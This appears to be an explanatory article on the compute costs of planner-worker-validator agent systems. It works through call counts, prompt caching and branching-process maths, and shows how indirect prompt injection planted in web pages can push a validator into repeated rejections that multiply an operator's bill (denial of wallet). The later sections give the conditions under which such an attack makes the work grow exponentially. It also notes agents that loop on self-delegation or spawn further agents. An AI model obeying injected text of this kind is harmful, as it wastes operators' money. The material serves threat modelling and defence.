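# How Planner-Worker-Validator Agent Systems Multiply Compute Costs, and How Prompt Injection Exploits This

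## What is a planner-worker-validator system, and who pays for its calls?

A planner-worker-validator system is software that answers a request by dividing it among several AI agents. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The planner divides the request into sub-tasks, workers carry them out, and a validator accepts or rejects their results. Developers use these systems for jobs too long or too varied for a single pass, such as writing software or compiling research. The validator is meant to catch mistakes before they reach the user. Each step is a paid request to a model, and each rejection triggers more steps, so anyone who can influence what the validator rejects can also affect how much the system costs to run.

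### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks for a report on heat pumps in five countries, with one part for each. The request first goes to the orchestrator, which is ordinary software with no language model in it. The orchestrator starts the agents, passes messages between them and enforces any limits its developers have set. It sends the request to the planner, which writes five sub-tasks. The one for Poland might require 600 words on sales since 2020 and the current subsidy, with at least three sources. The orchestrator then starts a worker for each sub-task.

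The worker with the Polish part is a language model, so it can only take in and put out text. To search the web or open a page, it writes a request for a tool. The orchestrator runs the search, sends the results back to the model, and fetches whichever page the model picks. After a few rounds, the worker has enough material and writes a draft.

The validator then checks the draft against the requirements and finds two sources where the planner required three. The validator only outputs text, in this case a rejection with a reason. The orchestrator acts on it, typically by running the worker again with the old draft and the objection as input. The second draft passes. Once all five parts have passed, a last step combines them into one answer to the user's question.

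A validator can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. A ten-line program can count sources and costs almost nothing to run. But it cannot check whether a paragraph explains the subsidy properly, so many systems use a model for at least some of the checking.

### What a call costs

The orchestrator makes one model call each time it sends text to a model and gets text back. The model's provider charges for the tokens the model reads and writes, usually at a higher rate for those it writes. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. The model's context is everything it reads in one call.

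The model retains nothing between calls, so each call must include the worker's instructions, the pages it has already opened and its own earlier messages. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and the worker opens four pages of 3,000 tokens each, one per call, then writes its draft in a fifth call. Not counting the worker's own short messages, the five calls contain 1,000, 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 13,000 tokens of input. The operator pays for 35,000 input tokens, although they contain only 13,000 tokens of different text, because the model processes earlier text again in each call. It processes the first page four times. Many providers discount text that they processed moments before, which reduces the cost of this repetition but doesn't eliminate it.

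The operator is whoever runs the system and holds the account with the model provider. Users of a commercial research assistant often pay a flat subscription or nothing, so they pay no more for a request that costs the operator ten times as much as usual. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal account is both user and operator. An operator with its own hardware isn't billed per token, but each call uses machine time. The people who write the web pages that workers read pay nothing, but a long page adds to the cost of every later call that includes it in the context.

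### VeriMAP, a published example

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VeriMAP, in enough detail to follow it step by step. The paper calls the worker an "executor", the validator a "verifier" and the orchestrator a "coordinator".

VeriMAP's planner writes its plan as a graph. Each node is a sub-task, and the links show which sub-tasks depend on the results of others. A node contains an instruction, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the checks that the output must pass. The planner writes these checks before any worker starts. Workers see only their own sub-task and the results it depends on, not the user's original request, so the planner uses the checks to apply its knowledge of the whole job to each sub-task.

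Some checks are short Python programs that an interpreter runs on the worker's output, producing an error message if something is wrong. Others are plain-language instructions. For each of these, the verifier sends the output and the check to a model, which returns an explanation if the output fails. A single failed check fails the sub-task. The mix of checks depends on the work. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, Xu and colleagues counted an average of 14.15 Python checks and 2.41 plain-language checks per task. On MultiHopRAG, whose questions require searching several documents, the averages were 0.25 and 7.36. The heat pump report resembles the MultiHopRAG tasks, so most of its checks would each require a model call.

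When a check fails, the system retries the sub-task by sending it back to the worker with the earlier results added to its context. In one published example, a mathematics olympiad problem asks for a number that never solves a certain equation, whatever value the equation's parameter takes. The worker answered −2 and 2. A Python check substituted both numbers and found that −2 solves the equation for every value of the parameter, the opposite of what the problem asked for. With this result in its context, the worker answered 2, which is correct. In a comparison system, the validator was a model that had only the sub-task's instruction to judge by, and it accepted −2 and 2.

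VeriMAP allows three attempts by default. If all three fail, the coordinator adds the records of what happened to the original planning prompt and has the planner write a new plan. Execution then restarts at the beginning of the new plan, so in the heat pump report the system could research four accepted parts again because the fifth had failed. By default, the system stops after five rounds and reports a failure.

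A retry therefore repeats one piece of work with a longer context. Re-planning changes the work itself, and the new plan may have more sub-tasks than the old one. VeriMAP replaces the whole plan. A planner can also replace only the rejected sub-task with one or more new ones. The number it creates each time strongly affects how much the total grows.

Operators have good reason to accept the repetition. Re-planning raised the share of problems VeriMAP solved from 31.08% to 40.54% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 32.00% to 41.20% on the olympiad problems. Xu and colleagues estimate that the extra cost over a single agent was only on the order of a tenth of a cent per task, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as planner and the cheaper GPT-4o mini as worker and verifier. But that figure is an average over short benchmark problems with no attacker, so it is a poor guide to what the most expensive request could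 cost an operator.

Even without an attacker, VeriMAP's verifier sometimes rejected correct work, and each false rejection can trigger another paid attempt. It did this at a rate of 21.62% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 18.57% on HumanEval, an easier set of programming tasks. The comparison system's looser validator almost never rejected correct work (0.00% and 0.68%), but on BigCodeBench-Hard it accepted wrong work at a rate of 71.62%, compared with 22.97% for VeriMAP.

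### Prompt injection and denial of wallet

An attacker who wants to cause such false alarms would usually use prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the request. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, email, shared document or tool output for an agent to read. Every page that the heat pump workers open exposes the system to indirect injection. The attacker needs no account with the operator and may not even know who the operator is. If a worker copies the text into its draft, the text also reaches the validator, where it may cause repeated rejections.

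Many prompt injections are meant to steal data or make an agent do something harmful. One meant to run up the victim's bill is a denial-of-wallet attack. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a customer supplies a small program and a cloud company runs it whenever a request arrives, adding machines as traffic grows and charging for what each run uses. If the customer ran the program on their own server, a flood of junk requests would cause an outage, which is called denial of service. A serverless platform can handle much of the flood, so the website stays up, but the customer is charged for the junk requests.

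Language models sold by the token have the same weakness. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, keeps a list of risks that includes *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. That entry describes denial of wallet as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing. In that description the attacker keeps sending requests, but in a system of agents the victim's own orchestrator can make the calls, and one paragraph on a web page may be enough to start them.

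### How security bodies classify the risk

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its broad heading for attacks that run up a victim's costs by driving an AI service beyond its normal load is *Cost Harvesting*. MITRE separates this from resource hijacking, in which attackers want the computing power for their own use, because a cost harvester gains only the damage to the victim. Attackers can send many simple queries or a few that need a lot of computing power. ATLAS has a separate entry for a third method, which applies to agents.

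That entry, MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, covers attacks that use prompt injection or poisoned tool output to push an agent into expensive, needless tool calls. The effects include excessive query fan-out, where one step triggers many searches, and self-delegation loops, where an agent keeps assigning itself new tasks. The definition fits a manipulated planner or worker very well. It does not mention a validator that withholds approval, although the outcome for the operator would be much the same.

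In August, OWASP (2026) published the newest edition of its ten greatest risks for applications built on language models. Unbounded consumption, the failure to limit how much work a model can be made to do, rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor, explains that the entry's emphasis has moved from outages to unequal costs, and quotes OWASP on attackers who set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". By Invicti's account, OWASP also no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient, and calls for controls that count tokens and cap spending. In the heat pump example, a limit on requests would have counted only the user's single request, however much work followed.

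The rise to sixth place is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for the rest. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on the incident records alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the incident count is not enough to confirm it.

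*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's other list, which is specific to agents. Its eighth entry, "Cascading Failures", describes false signals that spread through automated pipelines and do more damage as they go. According to SC Media, a trade publication, OWASP uses the term for an initial defect that is amplified until it affects the whole system, and counts feedback among the symptoms. If a validator wrongly rejects a result, which leads to a new plan, and then rejects the results of that plan too, that is a cascade in this sense. However, a cascade can cause any kind of harm, not only a large bill.

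*Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, a threat entry from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), comes closest to the system described here. Banks and technology companies develop shared software and standards through FINOS. The entry, still marked as in development, is part of a reference design for multi-agent systems, and it links the threat to designs in which a supervisor divides work among workers. It lists costly prompts, the splitting of large documents into pieces, and poorly throttled agent loops as causes, none of which requires an attacker. The related controls include rate limits and alerts for unusual spending, which may indicate either a denial of wallet or an accidental runaway loop.

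## How many model calls does an ordinary request cause?

Without an attacker, the heat pump request takes 22 model calls if every worker needs three calls and the validator accepts every draft. The count rises only in proportion to the number of rejections, as long as each one leads to a plain retry. The token bill grows faster than the number of calls because later calls contain more text.

### Counting the calls

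The planner makes one call to write the plan. Each of the n sub-tasks then needs w worker calls and one validator call, and a last call combines the accepted parts:

calls = 1 + n(w + 1) + 1

With five countries and three calls per worker, the request causes 1 + 5 × 4 + 1 = 22 model calls. With ten countries, it causes 42. The total grows linearly, so doubling the number of sub-tasks roughly doubles the number of calls.

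Each rejection adds four calls, because the worker repeats its three and the validator repeats its one. Suppose the validator rejects 20% of drafts, whether they are first attempts or retries. A sub-task then takes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 attempts on average, and the expected total is 2 + 5 × 4 × 1.25 = 27 calls. Limiting each sub-task to three attempts only lowers the total to 26.8, since only one sub-task in 25 reaches a third attempt. The 20% rate is plausible, since VeriMAP's verifier rejected correct work about that often on programming tasks.

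If the validator rejects everything, the limit on attempts sets the total. Three attempts at each of the five sub-tasks make 60 calls, or 62 with the plan and a final answer written from whatever the workers produced. That is 2.8 times the number without rejections, and the most that retries alone can cause under this limit. With no limit, the calls would continue until someone stopped the system. This assumes that a rejection leads to another attempt at the same sub-task. If the planner instead replaces the sub-task with several new ones, the number of calls can grow much faster.

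The example is small by current standards. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) notes that research and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session. If each worker needed 30 model calls, the same request would take 157. A validator that opens the sources or runs code also needs more than one call.

Real runs vary widely around such averages. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software repair problems four times each. The most expensive attempt at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a much smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, between runs with identical task descriptions. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off as cost rose, and in the expensive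 runs the models more often returned to files they had already viewed or edited. Models also generally used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve, probably because they have no reliable way to detect a hopeless task and stop.

### Why tokens grow faster than calls

Suppose an agent makes N calls in one continuous context. The first call contains s tokens, and each call adds t tokens that all later calls read again. The second call then reads s + t tokens, the third s + 2t, and so on. Added up, the input is

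input tokens = N·s + t·N(N − 1)/2

The first term is the input from sending the instructions N times. In the second, N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of an earlier and a later call, and the model reads the earlier call's text again for each pair. This term is quadratic, so once it is much larger than the first, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input.

With the heat pump worker's figures (s = 1,000 and t = 3,000), five calls use 35,000 input tokens, ten use 145,000 and twenty use 590,000.

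The number of tokens a retry adds therefore depends on whether the orchestrator keeps the old context. A worker that makes three such calls reads 12,000 tokens. If the validator rejects two drafts and the worker continues in the same context, it makes nine calls and reads 117,000 tokens, nearly ten times as many tokens for three times as many calls. If each attempt starts with a fresh context, the total is 36,000 tokens plus the old drafts and objections, but the worker loses the pages it had read and may have to open them again.

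Dividing the work can also save tokens. Five workers making three calls each read 60,000 tokens in total. A single agent making the same 15 calls in one context would read 330,000, because it would still be rereading the Polish pages while it worked on the fifth country.

### What prompt caching changes

The discount on repeated text comes from prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists prices of $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones for Claude Opus 4.8, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in May 2026.

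That discount cuts the price of re-reading to a tenth, but the amount of re-reading still grows quadratically with the number of calls. If the example worker makes 50 calls, it reads 3,725,000 tokens, of which only 148,000 are new. Even with the discount, the repeated tokens make up about 70% of the input bill, leaving aside any extra charge for storing text in the cache. Going from 50 calls to 100 multiplies the bill by 3.5 with caching, compared with 4 without it.

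OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically over a conversation, while cache hits keep the provider's computation linear. Under the price list, however, the operator pays for a cached token every time a call includes it.

Reading cached text accounts for a large part of real bills. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic*, a company blog post, breaks down one coding conversation that cost about $12.93. Cache reads made up half the cost by the time it reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. This is only one conversation, but *Harness or Model?* (2026) found a similar pattern across a set of coding tasks. Cache reads made up 58% or 65% of the cost on Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the software around the model, and about half on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

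The savings from caching are still large. Peng and colleagues followed one developer for 28 days and found that 99.3% of input came from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. Lumer and colleagues measured savings of 41% to 80% in research agents built on four models. Their agents had 10,000 tokens of instructions, and caching only those instructions saved about as much as caching the whole context. Most of the saving in that experiment therefore came from the N·s term, so the result is weaker evidence about long sessions in which tool results dominate.

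The discount also depends on how the orchestrator arranges the text. According to Bolin, changing the available tools or switching models mid-conversation can cause a cache miss, after which the model has to process the old text again. An orchestrator keeps the discount on earlier text if it adds the validator's objection at the end of the context, but loses it if it rewrites the instructions at the top.

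Limiting the context length ends the quadratic growth. Codex, for example, replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. If each call contains at most C tokens, N calls contain at most N·C, so the total grows at most linearly with N. But C can be very large, since Claude Opus 4.8 accepts up to a million tokens in one call.

### What checking costs in practice

In the best measurements, validation raises cost by much less than the formula for calls suggests, with its one extra call for every three by a worker. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, using seven models on selected tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In four of the designs, a separate, cheaper critic model tests the result and reports any defects to the agent. These designs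 raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost of the same agent without the added checking. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.6 points at 1.00 to 1.04 times the cost. These costs include the agent's repairs.

The increase is small partly because the critic reviews the work only once. If it objects, the agent revises the work, and the orchestrator accepts the new version without another review.

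Zhang and colleagues also tried more critics and more rounds on Terminal-Bench. Extra critics don't add revisions, because the agent receives all their objections together and revises once, but each extra round may add one.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
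| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The critics cost about $0.14 per run both with four critics and with four rounds. The difference in total cost comes mainly from the coding agent, which cost $0.48 with four critics and $0.63 with four rounds. For an operator, the number of times a worker has to start again therefore affects cost more than the number of critics reviewing its result. With only 31 tasks, the accuracy differences between the larger settings are too small to rank them with confidence, and a second round lowered the score of one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 60.7% to 58.3%.

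Another group of designs in the same study roughly measures the cost of a groundless rejection. When the agent first tried to finish, the orchestrator told it that a check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place and the message named no defect. The agent's next attempt to finish was final. This rejection raised the average cost to between 1.60 and 1.76 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench, and to between 1.48 and 1.56 times on SWE-bench Verified. When the rejection was worded as a user message, the agent typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 when the orchestrator only asked it to review its changes. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.2 points across the two benchmarks because some of the work was in fact unfinished. But the critics achieved similar or larger gains for much less money, presumably because they could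 approve good work and identify the problems in the rest.

A validator in commercial use may reject very few results. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates an AI business analyst sold by the author's company, Leni. The system scored 91.25% on 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for the underlying model alone. The verification step accounted for only 1.5 points of the 11-point gain, and better prompting and structure accounted for most of the rest. The verifier checked 397 results and rejected eight, all of which contained real errors. The system repaired six of these, but the verifier also approved 32 wrong results.

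At that rejection rate, about 2%, the heat pump request would take 22.4 calls on average instead of 27. Leni also limits the cost by running the loop at most twice and using a small specialised model as the verifier. The company estimates that this model costs about a tenth as much per call as a leading general one. However, it found only one error in five, and a stricter verifier would presumably cause more retries.

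Leni's planner changed its plan much more often. It did so in about 38% of tasks on GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, mostly because a source had failed. An operator therefore can't treat re-planning alone as a sign of an attack.

Checking the messages that agents send each other also increases token use. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a controller that diagnoses faulty messages and repairs them. The controller raised token use per task by 20% with GPT-5.6-Terra and by 51% with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. With the GPT model, it used no tokens on repairs, so nearly all of the increase came from looking for problems.

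### Several agents compared with one

The most familiar figures on multi-agent systems come from Anthropic's 2025 description of the system behind its research feature. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. The often-repeated figure of fifteen is relative to a chat. Multi-agent systems used only about four times as many tokens as single agents, and even that ratio is rough because people don't bring the same tasks to a chat as to a research system.

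In January 2026, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reported that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some of the extra tokens come from giving several agents the same context, and some from the messages between them.

Independent measurements are broadly compatible with that range. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. Teams with a central coordinator, which are closest to a planner with workers, had an overhead of 285%, or nearly four times the single agent's total. The overhead was 58% for agents that worked without communicating and 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between workers. The paper describes these figures as token budgets, but its definitions suggest that it counted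 turns, so they are a better guide to the amount of work than to its cost. The effect on success ranged from an 81% relative improvement in financial analysis to a 70% decline in a planning game where each step depended on the one before.

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that in clinical prediction, a single agent used about 1,900 tokens per case, a majority vote about 6,300, and more structured teams 17,000 to 20,000. The paper's own method used 15,500 tokens and was the most accurate. This method saved tokens by calling an arbitrator only when the agents disagreed.

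Coordination can use a large share of a system's tokens. In a puzzle-solving system described in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), work on the puzzles used only 46% to 56% of the tokens, and designing the team and routing messages used the rest. Coordination's share should also depend on which agents can message each other. Five workers who report only to a planner need five channels. Letting all the workers message each other adds ten more, and the number of these added channels grows quadratically with the size of the team.

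Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web development tasks. The total number of tokens, which the operator pays for, rose with every increase in team size, although tokens per agent fell at first and were lowest at around eight agents.

At least one paper reports the opposite result. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs. The two groups had different tasks, and the single agents had the most token-intensive kind, so this doesn't show that multi-agent systems use fewer tokens for the same work. But dividing the work also reduced the amount of text in each agent's calls, as separate contexts did in the heat pump example.

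## When does a rejecting validator make the number of calls grow exponentially?

The number of calls grows exponentially when each sub-task leads to more than one new sub-task on average. This happens when the planner replaces each rejected sub-task with several new ones and the validator rejects enough of those. If the average is below one, the expected total number of calls is finite even without a limit. Retries of the same sub-task can also go on forever, but the total then grows only linearly because each round adds the same number of calls.

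### Retries add calls, re-planning can multiply them

A retry doesn't change the number of open sub-tasks. Even if the validator rejected every draft of the heat pump report, each round would add 20 calls, so the number of calls would grow linearly.

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), which studies attacks that send an agent back to earlier work, gives a general formula for this case. The agent moves between states, and a matrix Q holds the probability of each move. If the spectral radius of Q (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ contains the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its cost per visit, then adding the results, gives the expected total cost.

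The heat pump worker needs only two states, working (three calls) and checking (one call). Work always leads to a check, and a check leads back to work with probability q, the chance of a rejection. Q has the rows (0, 1) and (q, 0), its spectral radius is √q, and the expected number of visits to each state is 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.2, this gives 27 calls for the whole request, the same as the simpler calculation in the previous section.

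In this model the agent is in only one state at a time, so the probabilities of moving from one state to the others add up to at most 1, and so the spectral radius is also at most 1. Even if every check sends the agent back to work, total compute grows only in proportion to the number of visits, as long as each visit uses the same amount.

Re-planning can break that restriction. Suppose the planner replaces the rejected Polish sub-task with three narrower ones, on sales, the subsidy and the outlook for next year. Three workers each write a draft, and the validator checks all three. If it rejects them all and the planner splits each sub-task into three again, there are nine open sub-tasks, and another round of rejection and splitting makes 27.

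Designers have a good reason to build systems this way. Repeating a task that is too hard for the worker achieves little, but the worker may be able to complete smaller steps. In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), a worker attempted a task first, and the system called the planner only if the worker reported failure. The planner then split the task into typically three to five steps, and the same procedure applied to each step, down to a maximum depth. With GPT-3.5, this method completed 44% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 52% in TextCraft, a crafting game. Retrying the whole task instead completed 30% and 15%, slightly worse than a single attempt (32% and 19%).

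The depth limit caps the number of worker runs in such a design. ADaPT used up to four levels in TextCraft, so if every plan had five steps, one task could start at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 worker runs. In ADaPT the worker judges its own success, but rejections from a separate validator would cause the same branching. Some systems branch even when nothing fails, such as *ReCAP* (2025), where the planner keeps splitting a sub-task until each piece is a single action that the agent can carry out.

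Other forms of re-planning don't branch. In Xu and colleagues' VeriMAP system, only one plan is active at a time. With five sub-tasks in every plan, three attempts at each and five rounds, the heat pump request could cause at most 5 × (1 + 60) = 305 calls. The number of calls would grow exponentially only if each new plan were longer than the last by a constant factor.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a task planner that repairs only the failed part of a plan. Its planning phase takes 1 + K + R model calls, where K is the number of sub-goals and R is the number of repairs after rejections. R can't exceed K, so planning five sub-goals takes at most 11 calls. The verifier is a hand-written program, so it uses no tokens. When a step fails during execution, a repair takes at most two calls. In tests with deliberately introduced failures, re-planning the whole task took 2.4 to 3.3 times as many model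 calls as repairing only the failed part, for the same rate of recovery.

### The reproduction number

Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process. Francis Galton raised the problem in the nineteenth century, when he asked how likely a family name was to die out. In the simplest version, each individual independently has a random number of offspring, with the same probabilities for everyone. Here the individuals are sub-tasks, and their offspring are the new sub-tasks that the planner creates after a rejection.

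Suppose the validator rejects each sub-task with probability q, and the planner replaces each rejected sub-task with b new ones. Each sub-task then directly produces qb new ones on average. This average is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, where it means the average number of people one patient infects.

If the first plan has n sub-tasks, the first round of re-planning adds nqb on average. The second adds n(qb)², because each of the new sub-tasks again causes qb more, and so on. The expected total is

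n(1 + qb + (qb)² + …) = n/(1 − qb), if qb is below 1

A retry is the case b = 1. The reproduction number is then q, which can't exceed 1, and the formula becomes n/(1 − q), as in the calculation with retries.

If qb is exactly 1, each round is on average as large as the last. The process is certain to end at some point, but the expected total is infinite, because a few runs become extremely long. Above 1, the rounds grow on average, and a run ends only if chance cuts it short early. The probability s that everything descended from one sub-task eventually ends is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

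s = (1 − q) + q·sᵇ

A line ends if the validator accepts the sub-task, or if it rejects the sub-task and all b new lines end. With b = 3 and q = 0.5, the chance s that a line ends is about 0.62. The heat pump request finishes only if all five parts of the report end, and the chance of that is 0.62 to the fifth power, or about 9%. Without a limit, the other 91% of requests would run forever.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) shows that the same threshold applies to agents that start other agents. If each agent makes b attempts to start another and the system approves each attempt with probability p, the population can grow without limit only if p exceeds 1/b. In simulations where each agent started an average of three others, the populations that grew reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations.

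### The heat pump report with re-planning

Suppose the planner replaces every rejected sub-task of the heat pump report with three new ones (b = 3), and the validator rejects 20% of drafts (q = 0.2). The reproduction number is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The plan starts with five sub-tasks. The first round of re-planning adds three on average, the second 1.8, the third 1.08, and so on. The expected total is 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 sub-tasks.

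An average of 12.5 tasks, at four calls each, takes 50 calls. The validator rejects 20% of the tasks, or 2.5 on average, and each rejection adds one planner call. With the first plan and the final answer, the total is 50 + 2.5 + 2 = 54.5 calls, about twice the 27 that retries would take at the same rejection rate.

If the validator rejects everything, the planner starts with 5 sub-tasks and adds 15, 45, 135, 405 and 1,215 over five rounds of re-planning, for a total of 1,820. Working on and checking these takes 7,280 calls. Re-planning takes another 605, one for each sub-task replaced. The first plan and the final answer bring the total to 7,887 calls. Five rounds of retries with the same validator would have taken 122 calls.

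The next table gives the expected number of sub-tasks for several rejection rates, always starting from five sub-tasks and creating three for each rejection.

| Rejection probability | Reproduction number | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 33.3% | 1 | 30 | 55 | infinite |
| 50% | 1.5 | 104 | 855 | infinite |
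| 100% | 3 | 1,820 | 442,865 | infinite |

Below the threshold, further rounds soon add almost nothing. Above it, the number of rounds that the orchestrator allows determines nearly the whole bill.

The number of sub-tasks varies widely between requests, even below the threshold. At a rejection rate of 20%, about a third of requests (0.8⁵ = 33%) have no rejections and stop at five sub-tasks. Others need far more than the average of 12.5, and the standard deviation is 10.6. An operator could therefore see some requests use several times the average number of sub-tasks even when nobody is attacking the system.

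### Which rejection rates are realistic?

The number of calls grows exponentially when q exceeds 1/b, which is 33% if the planner creates three new sub-tasks and 20% if it creates five. VeriMAP's rate of false rejections on difficult programming tasks, about 22%, would exceed the threshold for five. The commercial business analyst in the previous section rejected only about 2% of results, which gives a reproduction number of 0.06 with three new sub-tasks.

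Some verifiers reject far more. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that formally checks an agent's plans before the agent may act on them. In an airline customer-service test with GPT-5.4-mini, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt when the planner could use a library of verified sub-plans, and 23.3% passed without it. The system retried a rejected plan up to eight times, so the number of attempts could only grow linearly. If it had instead split each rejected plan into three new pieces of work with the same chance of rejection, the reproduction numbers would have been about 1.5 with the library and 2.3 without it.

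These results also show a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that rejections are independent. If they were, all nine attempts without the library would have failed in about 9% of planning turns (0.767⁹), but 37% (22 of 60) ended without a verified plan. The same specification violations persisted across attempts because correcting them required a different plan. With the library, only 3 of 68 turns failed, since most of the remaining errors were syntax errors that the planner could correct.

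How a validator combines its checks also affects q. If a sub-task has to pass every check, as in VeriMAP, and each of ten independent checks wrongly fails correct work 2% of the time, the validator rejects 18% of correct work. At 5% per check, it rejects 40%, which is above the threshold for exponential growth when each rejection creates three new sub-tasks. Xu and colleagues mention giving the checks different weights as a possible alternative.

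In an honest system, q should fall as the sub-tasks get smaller, because that is why the system splits them. Suppose the validator rejects 60% of the five original parts, 30% of the sub-tasks that replace them, and 10% from then on. The first four rounds contain 5, 9, 8.1 and 2.4 sub-tasks on average, and all rounds together contain about 26. The reproduction number starts at 1.8 but soon drops below 1, which ends the growth. A high rejection rate in the first round is therefore not enough to cause runaway growth.

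If a validator rejects work for reasons unrelated to difficulty, splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't make it more likely to pass. This matters most in an attack, because the acceptance condition can determine nearly the whole cost. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) tests this in conversations designed to use up the tokens of scammers' AI systems. In the full versions, the acceptance conditions kept the exchange going for all 50 rounds. With the same context and pattern of calls but a relaxed condition, the exchange ended within two rounds and cost less than 1% as much. One version required several agents to keep disagreeing. Without that requirement, they finished after one round, so the number of agents alone did not explain the cost. These exchanges were loops with a fixed limit on rounds. In a system that branches, an impossible condition would also increase the number of sub-tasks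 in every round.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't affect every sub-task. The text has to reach the new sub-tasks too, or the validator will accept them and the growth will stop. A simple extension of the branching model gives the condition for exponential growth. This condition is calculated from assumptions, and no experiment has yet established the values for a real system.

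Suppose a sub-task that meets the injected text is always rejected, and call such a sub-task poisoned. The planner replaces it with b new ones, and each of those meets the text with probability c, independently of the others. Sub-tasks that descend from clean work never meet it. One poisoned sub-task then causes bc new poisoned ones on average, so poisoned work grows without limit only if

bc > 1

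The text has to reach more than a third of the new sub-tasks if there are three, or more than a fifth if there are five. If the injection succeeds in only a fraction a of the sub-tasks the text reaches, the condition for growth through successful injections becomes abc > 1.

An attack can more than double the number of sub-tasks without meeting this condition. Suppose one of the five heat pump parts meets the text, b is 3, c is 0.2, and the validator rejects 20% of clean work as before. The reproduction number of poisoned work is 0.6, so the poisoned sub-task leads to 2.5 poisoned ones on average, including itself. Each of these also creates 2.4 clean sub-tasks, and each clean one grows to 2.5 through ordinary rejections. The affected part therefore needs 2.5 + 2.5 × 2.4 × 2.5 = 17.5 sub-tasks, and the other four need ten between them. The request takes 27.5 sub-tasks instead of 12.5, an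 amplification factor of 2.2 counted in sub-tasks.

The factor rises steeply near the threshold. With c = 0.3, bc is 0.9 and the request takes 72.5 sub-tasks, 5.8 times as many as without the attack. If the text reaches every new sub-task, the affected part alone grows to 364 sub-tasks after five rounds and roughly triples with each further round.

The value of c depends on the material and the design. It may be close to 1 if the planner splits the Polish part into questions that all lead to the same page, or if the orchestrator copies the rejected draft, including the injected text, into every new worker's context. It may be small if the new workers start with clean contexts and look for different sources.

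The assumption that clean work never leads back to the text favours the operator. If every new sub-task has the same probability c of meeting it, whatever its parent, ordinary rejections help to spread the attack. The overall rejection probability is then c + (1 − c)q, and growth requires

b(c + (1 − c)q) > 1

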